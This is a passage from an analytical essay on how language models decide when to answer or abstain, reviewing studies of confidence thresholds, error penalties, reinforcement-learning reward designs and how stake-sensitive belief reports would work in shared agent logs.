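These results bear on the negative scores in the SimpleQA test, which Kalai and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence. They may be right, but they didn't measure the models' confidence, and a model with good estimates would get the same score if it failed to act on them. They did find a partial remedy, which is to have the model answer each question twice, check whether its answers are consistent, and abstain if they aren't. This raised scores at every penalty they tried above 0. At λ = 1, for example, GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

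### GPT-4o's threshold of 77%

A model may have a threshold even if nobody gives it one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for such a threshold in GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice ones with four options.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The experimenters recorded the token probability of the chosen option, which they had calibrated on a separate 1,000 questions. They also asked each model afterwards to rate its answer on the ten-step confidence scale. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, to abstain. Because they had already measured confidence by then, the decision to abstain couldn't have affected the measurement.

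GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which ones much better than three rival explanations did: how hard the question was, how easily a search could find relevant text, and what the question was about. To find the threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

Pr(abstain) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty))),

and looked for the confidence at which GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain. This was about 77%. By the formula t/(1 − t), someone with that threshold treats a wrong answer as about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good.

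GPT-4o shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises, and 77% is the midpoint of that shift. According to the fitted curve, it would still abstain about 27% of the time at 97% confidence, and would answer about 27% of the time at 57%. The midpoint also depends on the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and a reminder that it was better to be safe than sorry. A prompt that urged less caution might well lower the midpoint.

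Abstaining so often raised GPT-4o's accuracy only a little, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it answered when it could abstain. With an error penalty of 1, it would have scored 0.27 per question by answering them all and 0.17 by abstaining as it did. With a penalty of 3, abstaining would have raised its score from −0.45 to −0.10.

### Stating the threshold outright

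In the last phase of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, T, so they didn't have to derive it from a penalty. They told the models to rate privately, from 0 to 100, how likely their answer was to be right, and to answer if the rating was above T. Otherwise, the models were to output "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

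GPT-4o abstained more as the instructed threshold T rose, and T influenced its decisions about as much as its earlier confidence did. But it was more cautious than the instruction required, especially when it was less confident. At a confidence of 80%, it should answer whenever T is below 80, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a T of about 46. The same fitted line puts this point at a T of about 10 when its confidence is 60%, and about 73 when its confidence is 95%.

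The line's slope was 1.80, so an extra percentage point of confidence offset a 1.8-point increase in the threshold. A model that compared its confidence directly with T would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Two models with the same confidence and the same instruction can therefore make different decisions, and a user who writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" can't assume that the model will apply a 90% threshold.

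### Steering Gemma's confidence

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. To test for a causal link, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity while it was answering. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which that preference was weak. They subtracted the average activity for the second group from the average for the first to get a direction that should correspond to higher confidence. They then added or subtracted this direction as Gemma processed 500 other questions.

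Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift in probability from the abstain option to the real answers, and 26% from a change in how confidence led to a decision.

The experiment shows that this direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence that an answer is right. Gemma outputs whichever option has the highest probability, so lowering the probability of "abstain" is almost the same as making it abstain less. The two groups of questions differed in how attractive abstaining was, as well as in how strongly Gemma favoured its answer. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from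 59.2% to 53.7%, so the questions Gemma declined to answer under the low-confidence push weren't much harder than the ones it answered.

The two confidence measures also make it harder to identify a single threshold. Token probabilities and the ten-step ratings were only modestly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each measure predicted abstention even after controlling for the other, although the ratings were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, the internal activity just before the answer contained nearly all the information that either measure provided about the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures partially reflect a richer internal state. If so, neither number is exactly what the model compares with its threshold, and a threshold of 77% on one measure wouldn't be 77% on the other.

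### Whether the threshold or the confidence moved

When a model abstains more at higher stakes, its threshold may have risen or its confidence may have fallen, as Gao's credal pragmatism predicts for people. Kumaran and colleagues show why token probabilities measured after the model has read the instruction can't settle which happened. Once GPT-4o had the instruction and the option of abstaining, the probability of its most probable answer other than abstaining predicted abstention almost by itself, and the threshold added very little to the prediction.

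The probabilities of the five options add up to 1, so when "abstain" becomes more likely, the real answers have to become less likely. GPT-4o's measured confidence therefore already reflects the threshold, much as a person's remark that she "isn't sure enough" reflects both her confidence and her standard. The result above doesn't show that the instruction worked entirely by lowering the model's confidence.

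Kumaran and colleagues therefore rely on the confidence from the first phase. This confidence predicted abstention at every instructed threshold, so they infer that the instruction mainly changed the decision rule and left confidence unchanged. That inference isn't secure, because if an instruction to answer only above 90% lowered GPT-4o's confidence in every answer by ten points, the answers would keep the same order and first-phase confidence would predict abstention just as well. Offering the option to abstain may also have changed more than the decision rule, since GPT-4o's original choice was no longer its top-ranked real answer on about 18% of the questions.

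In Wang and colleagues' study, the models stated their confidence after reading the penalty, and it did not change with the penalty. This counts against Gao's account of how the models behave. But their rate of abstention did not change either, so there was no change in behaviour for either explanation to account for.

To tell whether a higher penalty changes a model's threshold or its confidence, an experimenter would need a model that does abstain more when the penalty rises. She could state the penalty, leave out the option of abstaining, and ask for an answer and a confidence level. If the confidence stayed the same at every penalty, a change in the threshold would better explain the abstentions.

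### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain part of the disagreement. When free to abstain, GPT-4o and the other three models did so between 27% and 82% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a Llama model but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time. Their conclusion that models use confidence to decide when to abstain therefore applies to models that abstain fairly often.

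The same model can behave quite differently in two tests. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but in RiskEval it abstained on hardly any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, even with a penalty of 100. The difference must come from the questions or the prompt.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often a model abstains. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model paraphrase the prompt 20 times. With 13 of the paraphrases, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and they used the paraphrase that produced the highest rate. An experimenter who tried only one wording would have concluded either that Gemma ignores thresholds or that it responds to them, depending on whether they tried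 the original prompt or that paraphrase.

Either a penalty of 1 for errors or a reward of 0.5 for abstaining sets the threshold at 0.5, so a model that maximizes its expected score should treat the two alike. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with both in a small comparison, but *I-CALM* (2026) found that the reward for abstaining matters more than the penalty. If that holds generally, models respond partly to how attractive abstaining sounds. That would help explain why GPT-4o abstained so readily when abstaining meant consulting an all-knowing adviser.

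The form of the answer may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues asked for a single digit, and "5" was as easy to output as any other. RiskEval's prompts asked models to give their best answer in their own words, which encourages them to answer before they consider abstaining. With Wu and colleagues' single prompt, the model also worked through the question before deciding whether to refuse, and it did better when the decision came in a separate prompt. Moon found that the answer format changed how often models abstained, but the stated threshold did not.

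The two studies in which abstention clearly rose with the threshold used SimpleQA, while the two with a weak or flat response used exam questions. A model may be better at detecting that an obscure award is unfamiliar than at detecting its own mistake in a physics problem. This could explain the whole pattern, but so could differences in the prompts, because no study varied question type and prompt separately. The newest model in the SimpleQA and RiskEval tests, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025, so these results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

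### Stakes described in words

Experiments that state the penalty for a wrong answer in points don't test whether a model can work out how bad a mistake would be. When a user mentions her aspirin allergy, the assistant has to work this out before it can apply any threshold. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of patients whose other illnesses make a wrong treatment more dangerous. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that made-up acronyms do less harm than made-up weight limits for a lift. They suggest that tests could leave the penalty unstated and score models by the harm each error would do, but add that assessing such harms is difficult.

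Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, gave five models 100 questions about leaving a partner, quitting a job, having children, moving away and making large investments. The models often asked for more information instead of answering outright or abstaining. DeepSeek's chat model asked six or more questions in 61.0% of its replies and o4-mini did so in 50.7%, while GPT-4o asked none in 42.3%. The models tended to ask more when the right decision was less obvious. Asking for more information is often the most sensible reply to a serious question, but a test with only "answer" and "abstain" doesn't allow it.

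These results don't show that the models were responding to the stakes. All 100 questions concerned major decisions and varied in how clear-cut they were. A model that asks just as many questions about minor decisions, such as which film to watch, would have produced the same figures.

In a second experiment, Cahyono and Subramanian compared high and low stakes using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. They subtracted its average internal activity on 50 low-stakes prompts from its average on 50 high-stakes prompts, then added the difference while the model answered everyday questions. Its replies became more hesitant and used words like "carefully" more often. Subtracting the difference on high-stakes prompts had the opposite effect. This suggests that the model represents something related to stakes and that this affects its tone. But in their example, when the user asked whether to go for a walk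 or do some stretching, the altered reply advised thinking hard before buying a laptop. The difference therefore seems to have included a topic as well as a level of caution.

The experiment didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether a threshold moved. A direct test would put the same factual question into a low-stakes and a high-stakes conversation, as with the cough medicine. A third version would state the penalty for a wrong answer in points. If a model abstained more when given the points penalty but not when the user mentioned the allergy, it could apply a stated penalty but not recognise one from what the user wrote.

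## Setting the threshold by prompt, by training or by an external rule

Suppose a developer knows the stakes and wants the assistant to require 98% confidence for the allergy question but only 80% for the quiz. She can state the threshold in the prompt and leave the model to apply it, or train the model with a penalty for wrong answers. She can also have the model answer every question, measure its confidence separately, and use ordinary software to withhold any answer whose confidence falls below the threshold.

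| | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question, with a threshold or penalty in words | An answer or an abstention, whichever the model produces |
| Training | Thousands of graded responses and a penalty for errors | A new version of the model, which answers or abstains by itself |
| External rule | The model's answer, a measure of its confidence, and a threshold | The same answer, or an abstention in its place |

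In the preprint *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried all three methods on trivia questions. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### What a prompt changes

Moon's prompts told a model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a threshold t. They also used Kalai and colleagues' scoring, with t points for abstaining. Some prompts included one more line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

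| | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase also made the models abstain slightly less. The line had a large effect even when the prompt mentioned no threshold, so the jump to 91% alone doesn't show that the models became careful because the stakes were high.

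An abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise. But Moon also tested four models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

Abstention rates can hide inconsistent decisions about individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer is fixed and it declines to give that answer at a threshold of 0.75, it can't consistently give it at 0.9. Without the extra line, Moon found such reversals on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the model, with an average of 13.5% across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. The experiment couldn't rule out that stating a threshold changed the models' confidence. But to explain a reversal, confidence would have to rise with the threshold, the opposite of what Gao predicts for people. A low reversal rate doesn't by itself show that a model uses thresholds well, since a model that always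 abstains has no reversals.

The models might have failed because they had no usable estimate of their own accuracy. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, told it the probability that the answer was right, stated a threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where following the rule scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.037. It rose to 0.182 when the prompt described an unspecified quiz question instead of a real one. Wu, Tam and colleagues had seen a similar contrast between real questions and a game of pure chance. One larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 with real questions, but when it had to supply the probability itself, raising the threshold changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

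Larger models can fail in the same way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with stated penalties ranging from 1 to 100, and the models almost never abstained on school maths problems. But the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues show that some leading models do respond to a stated threshold, so a developer can't know whether one will work without testing her own model and prompt.

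### A rule outside the model

For the external rule, Moon told the model never to abstain and recorded its answer. In a fresh conversation, Moon then measured the probability the model assigned to "true" for that answer. These probabilities were badly calibrated, so Moon used questions with known answers to convert each one into an estimate of how often answers with that probability are right. Software released the answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold t. Raising t can only remove answers, so the reversals that occurred with prompts cannot happen.

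| Threshold | Share answered, prompt with extra line | Share answered, external rule | Accuracy of those answers, prompt | Accuracy of those answers, external rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

At 0.5, the external rule scored clearly higher, because the prompt made the models withhold many answers worth giving. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 0.9 both methods scored about the same as never answering. RiskEval likewise found that a rule applied afterwards raised scores when stated penalties had not.

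This test favoured the external rule because the conversion used graded questions from the same two collections as the test, TriviaQA and PopQA. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the rule answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. That score implies that only about 52% of those answers were right. The conversion keeps the ranking of answers and changes only the cutoff, and the cutoff that suited TriviaQA was much too low for PopQA. When the conversion was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the rule was too cautious.

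Unless confidence scores are converted to probabilities, an operator can't calculate the threshold from the stakes. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had 11 models list the information a question required, score their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average score reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced coverage, the share of questions answered, only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduced coverage to 87.6%. Şenol doesn't treat these thresholds as probabilities, so an operator who knows that an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good can't simply enter 0.9, and has to try several settings on graded questions.

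A better measure of confidence would let a system release more answers at the same accuracy. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate version of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers. They trained it on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated it on another 500 questions. They compared this judge with the original model's own calibrated probability of "true" on 2,000 new questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On average, the judge raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

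Most of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the original measure let through only two of 2,000 answers and the judge let through about 21%. Of the answers the judge let through, 11.3% were wrong. Using the 8,000 grades only to recalibrate the original measure gave no improvement, because the ranking of the answers stayed the same.

The judge did less well on questions from another collection, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, about a third of the answers it released were marked wrong, when at most 15% should have been. Some of those answers may have been right, because the marking required an exact match with a listed answer. Human reviewers, assisted by AI, checked 150 responses from both collections and found that 40 marked wrong were right. Even after those corrections, Terven and colleagues couldn't show that the judge did better on NQ-Open than abstaining every time.

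### Training a model to follow a stated threshold

An external rule needs at least one extra query for every answer, and someone has to maintain the calibration. A developer might prefer to teach the model to apply whatever threshold the prompt states. Moon tried this with OLMo 3 7B, using 2,276 training questions and the external rule's decisions as the correct ones. One version saw thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 during training, and another saw 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They answered these shares of the test questions:

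| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although 0.3 is more lenient. Training on four thresholds fixed that and almost eliminated reversals on individual questions. The resulting model still failed a test that Moon had set in advance, which required its decisions at an untrained threshold to match the external rule at that threshold more closely than the rule at neighbouring thresholds. At 0.6, for instance, the model answered 19% of questions, close to the 18% that the external rule would have allowed at 0.7.

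The effect of the training also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. An operator who added that line to make replies shorter would have unknowingly removed nearly all the caution.

Fine-tuning of this kind gives the model the right decision for each training question. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries out responses and receives a reward for each one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and penalized errors by t/(1 − t), which makes t the right threshold for answering. The trained model abstained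 about equally often whatever the stated threshold, and it abstained too much even at t = 0. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning one strategy from so many different thresholds.

### Why the penalty disappeared

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), another preprint, offers a more specific explanation. ERT used GRPO, a common training method in which the model produces a group of responses to the same question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

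Suppose a group has eight responses, four of which are abstentions:

| The other four responses | Error penalty λ | Advantage of answering, with division | Advantage of answering, without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Any | +1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong answers | 9 | −1 | −4.5 |

With a penalty of 9, a wrong answer should discourage answering nine times as strongly as a right answer encourages it. After the division, the two effects are equal, as if the penalty were always 1. In any group with only two different rewards, if a share ρ of the responses gets the higher reward, those responses have an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the rest have −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), and neither expression contains the penalty. If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero. The penalty therefore affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers,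 wrong answers and abstentions together. These groups were rare and became rarer as training went on.

RLEC, the method that He and colleagues propose, drops the division. Without it, questions with strict thresholds can dominate training and make it unstable, because the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards at a threshold p by (1 − p)^b. At p = 0.9 and b = 1, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. The ratio is still 9, so the threshold is unchanged. During training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal early on and more stability later. When He and colleagues restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold.

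They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions and tested it on eight question sets covering maths, science and factual knowledge. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. A model trained with ERT hardly changed. On difficult competition maths, a model trained with RLEC responded smoothly to threshold changes of 0.01, even up to 0.95, although the thresholds used in training went no higher than 0.9.

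RLEC is meant to make a model's answers right at least as often as the stated threshold, so 81% falls short of the 90% required by a threshold of 0.9. The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA Verified, where the model could answer under 5% of the questions. Its accuracy there was 38 points too low on average across all the thresholds, and it scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but it didn't have a good estimate of its chance of being right to compare with it.

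A system can also meet an accuracy target on average while giving some answers that fall well below it. If nine answers each have a 0.99 chance of being right and a tenth has a 0.5 chance, their average accuracy is 0.94, which meets a target of 0.9. But with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, the tenth answer has an expected score of −4.

The signal can also be lost without the division. Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning without that step. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by only about two points, about the same as when the reward ignored the stated threshold. Their rewards were 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, as in RLEC with b fixed at 1, a setting that had also failed for He and colleagues. With these rewards, right and wrong answers always differ by exactly 1, so subtracting the average in a group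 with no abstentions removes the threshold entirely. However, the runs were short, and results varied too much between them to show which reinforcement learning design works best.

### A separate model for each penalty

The developer can avoid the problem by training one model for the quiz and another for the allergy question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained six copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copies differed only in the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0 to 20. The copy trained with no penalty answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. The copies trained with penalties of 1 to 5 gave wrong answers to fewer than 2% of the puzzles and abstained mostly on the hard ones.

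The same approach worked on competition maths with a larger model. The scores below follow from the rates that Mohamadi and colleagues report:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score per question at λ = 1 | Score per question at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | +0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | +0.60 | +0.35 |

For each of the two penalties, the model trained with that penalty performed best. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded in the right direction, but only weakly.

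Training can fail when the penalty is severe. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but later on only 10% of them. This method is therefore most likely to produce a useless model in cases like the allergy question, where the penalty is 49.

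Separate models also limit the user to penalties chosen in advance, and another part of the system has to decide which model gets each question. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest sending each question to the most cautious model first and passing it to a less cautious one whenever a model abstains. On the puzzles, this gave 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries. But the last model in the chain was trained without a penalty, so the chain almost always answers, and it would have to stop earlier for the allergic user.

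### Training the confidence and applying the threshold afterwards

After ERT failed, Wu and colleagues changed what the model had to learn. Their method, behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning, leaves the threshold out of the prompt. The model gives an answer with a confidence p, and software withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold.

The thresholds enter the training through the reward. Suppose they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model answers at every threshold below its stated confidence p. If a right answer earns 1 − t at threshold t and a wrong one loses t, the total over those thresholds is p − p²/2 for a right answer and −p²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these amounts gives the reward Wu and colleagues use. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², or q² − (p − q)², so the model does best by stating its true chance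 of being right, p = q. The developer can use a different spread of thresholds, for example one that gives more weight to very strict and very lenient users.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence on maths problems, then tested it on 100 harder ones. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5. Its accuracy also rose, from 29.1% to 39.5%.

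Wu and colleagues also report that the skill transfers to factual questions, since the same measure rose from 0.56 to 0.70 on SimpleQA. The ranking improved, but the stated confidence was still far too high. The model could answer only 5.8% of the questions. With a threshold of 0.5, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54.0% of all questions, while always abstaining would have been correct on 94.2%.

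Unlike RLEC, this method lets an operator inspect the confidence number and correct it for a new kind of question. RLEC compares the estimate with the threshold inside the model, so when the model answers but should have abstained, an operator can't tell from the answer which of the two was wrong. Having the confidence outside the model also makes it easier to check the system's caution afterwards.

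### Who supplies the stakes

Somebody has to choose the threshold or penalty in all these methods. When there is a separate model for each penalty, the developer chooses the penalty before anyone uses the model. The company that deploys the assistant can set an external rule, and the user can state a threshold in a prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt can lower a threshold stated there, which is a reason to keep important limits outside the prompt.

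Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the penalty should reflect both the consequences of an error and how long an answer takes to check, which can be milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof. The stakes then depend on what the user does next. If the allergic user will read the label whatever the assistant tells her, a wrong answer wastes a few seconds of her time, and the right penalty is far below 49.

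Users may also state the stakes wrongly. Someone who is tired of reading "I don't know" has a reason to say that nothing depends on the answer. Understating the stakes can do more harm than overstating them. Suppose a right answer earns one point and the assistant's credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the true penalty for a wrong answer is 49 and the user states 4, the assistant uses a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.98 and loses an average of 0.81 points per question. If the true penalty is 4 and the user states 49, it loses 0.081, a tenth as much. Small errors also matter more at the top of the scale, because moving a threshold from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the implied penalty.

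Most users state no penalty, so the system has to infer one. Suppose 20% of the people who ask about the medicine are allergic and the rest are writing quizzes. The expected score depends on the average penalty, 0.2 × 49 + 0.8 × 4 = 13, which gives a threshold of 0.929. Averaging the two thresholds would give 0.836, which is much too low. At a credence of 0.93, answering everyone gains an average of only 0.02 points per person. If the system first asks whether the user is allergic, it can answer the quiz writers and abstain for the allergic users, which gains an average of 0.52. Asking is worthwhile unless the user's lost time and irritation amount to more than half a point.

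A mistake can harm someone other than the person who asks. Suppose a carer asks about a medicine on behalf of an allergic child, and the assistant is 0.93 confident in its answer. A right answer saves the carer a trip to the pharmacy, worth 1 point. With a wrong one, the carer loses 4 points and the child loses 45. Counting only the carer's losses, the threshold is 0.8, so the assistant should answer. Adding the child's losses raises it to 0.98, so the assistant should abstain. If the carer sets the threshold, it accounts for the child's losses only if the carer chooses to include them.

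Adding up everyone's losses assumes that they are comparable and count equally. If the assistant instead used the strictest threshold that anyone affected would choose, it would never answer in this example, because the child gains nothing from a right answer and her own threshold is therefore 1. The company that runs the assistant has interests too. If it loses half a point in custom each time the assistant abstains, including that loss lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 0.97 for the child and from 0.8 to 0.7 for the quiz. Somebody has to decide whether to count the company's losses, and no training method can make that decision.

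When many people with different stakes will read the same answer, the assistant could follow Jeffrey and report only the probability. The failures on PopQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA limit how much this helps, because a reader can rely on "93%" only if the system's confidence is calibrated for the kind of question she asked.

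## What a report of an AI system's belief would mean

Another program may read a system's report. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a test server, where deleting the wrong file wastes a few minutes and the threshold for belief is 0.8. The agent is 93% confident that none of the company's programs still uses a certain file, so it writes "this file is safe to delete" in a log that other agents share. A second agent reads the entry while working on the live server, where the same mistake could stop customers' payments and the threshold is 0.98. What the second agent can learn from the entry depends on the rule the first agent followed when writing it.

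### One log entry and two thresholds

With a fixed cut-off of 0.9, the first agent records a belief, and the second can infer that the credence was at least 0.9. With a stake-sensitive threshold, the first agent also records a belief, since 0.93 is above 0.8. But the second agent can infer only that the credence was at least 0.8, and only if it knows the entry came from the test server. A third rule is to store the credence and apply a threshold only when an agent has to act. The first agent then writes "0.93" and deletes the file, and the second reads "0.93" and leaves the file alone.

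Suppose the log covers 100 files, with calibrated credences spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the live server, a right deletion earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 49. If the second agent treats every recorded belief as permission to delete, the results are:

| Rule for writing the log | Files the second agent deletes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.9 | 10 marked as believed | −15 |
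| Stake-sensitive threshold, 0.8 on the test server | 20 marked as believed | −80 |
| Stored credence | 2 with a credence above 0.98 | +1 |

A cautious agent could score 0 by ignoring everything marked as believed, so on the live server the stored credences add only one point over having no log. Their main benefit there is that the agent can't mistake a belief recorded under a lenient threshold for one recorded under a strict threshold.

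Writing "believed at 0.8" would also prevent that mistake, but not the opposite one. An agent on the live server with a credence of 0.93 records no belief, so an agent on the test server that relies on this log will keep a file whose deletion is worth an expected 0.65 points. Marking claims as believed also loses information when an agent combines them. If a job needs three entries to be true, three stored credences of 0.93 guarantee a probability of at least 0.79 that they all are. Three beliefs guarantee only 0.70 at a cut-off of 0.9, and only 0.40 at a cut-off of 0.8.

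A stored credence doesn't show whether the first agent will act on the claim, which a third agent may need to know if it is planning around what the first will do. The stake-sensitive record is better for that, because "believed" means the first agent is ready to delete the file. A credence is also only as clear as the claim it is about. If "safe" means that the risk is small enough for what is at stake, "this file is safe to delete" is a different claim on each server, and a credence in one is a poor guide to the other. A claim like "no program uses this file" avoids this problem because it means the same on both servers.

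The stake-sensitive report may be the most convenient for a person who wants an answer. The allergic user could rely on "I believe it contains no aspirin" without working out what to do with a probability. But she can rely on it only if the system has accurate information about what is at stake for her, and users sometimes misstate that.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes "thought logging", in which one system would examine another's algorithm and list its beliefs, goals and similar attitudes over time. Suppose such a log shows that an agent believed overnight that no program used the file and stopped believing it in the morning. If the threshold for belief is fixed, the agent's credence must have fallen. If the threshold depends on the stakes, it may have risen while the credence stayed the same, because somebody moved the agent to the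 live server. An auditor can tell these cases apart only if the log also includes the stakes or the credence. Chalmers allows for extensions that would also record an agent's reasons, which an auditor would very likely need under a stake-sensitive rule.

### One model in many conversations

The two agents could be copies of the same model, and it is then unclear whether the model believes that no program uses the file. The same problem arises when the assistant talks to the quiz writer and the allergic user at once, and it gets worse with more users.

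If all of a model's current conversations count together, it believes a claim only when its credence meets the strictest threshold among them. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is as serious as the allergy question, and the model is holding 5,000 at a time. The chance that at least one is that serious is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The model would then almost never believe anything at a credence below 0.98, and a quiz writer could not find out what it believed without knowing what other users were asking it.

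The alternative is to make belief relative to a conversation. Smith and colleagues offer independent support for this, pointing out that changing a language model's context easily modifies its beliefs. Someone who pastes in the text of the label has given the model new evidence, so its credence in that conversation should change whatever the threshold. A defender of the fixed cut-off therefore also has to say which conversation a report is about. But under a fixed cut-off, two conversations in which the model has the same credence always get the same answer about whether it believes the claim, while under a stake-sensitive threshold they may not.

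If the threshold for belief depends on the stakes, a regulator who asks whether a model believes a drug is safe would have to specify the stakes or accept a longer answer, such as "it believes this wherever the threshold is 0.93 or lower". That answer is accurate, but it is a roundabout way of giving the model's credence.

### Ward's behavioural definition

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of belief that mentions neither credences nor thresholds. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) restate it in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, a system believes a claim if it acts as though it observed that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. If it would act the same way in both cases, its behaviour doesn't reveal whether it believes the claim.

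An engineer can test this without measuring any credence. She shows the agent proof that no program uses the file, then proof that one does, and compares what it does each time with what it does normally. At a credence of 0.93, the agent's choices are:

| | Test server | Live server |
|---|---|---|
| What it normally does | Deletes the file | Keeps the file |
| After observing that no program uses it | Deletes the file | Deletes the file |
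| After observing that a program uses it | Keeps the file | Keeps the file |
| What it believes, by the definition | No program uses it | A program uses it |

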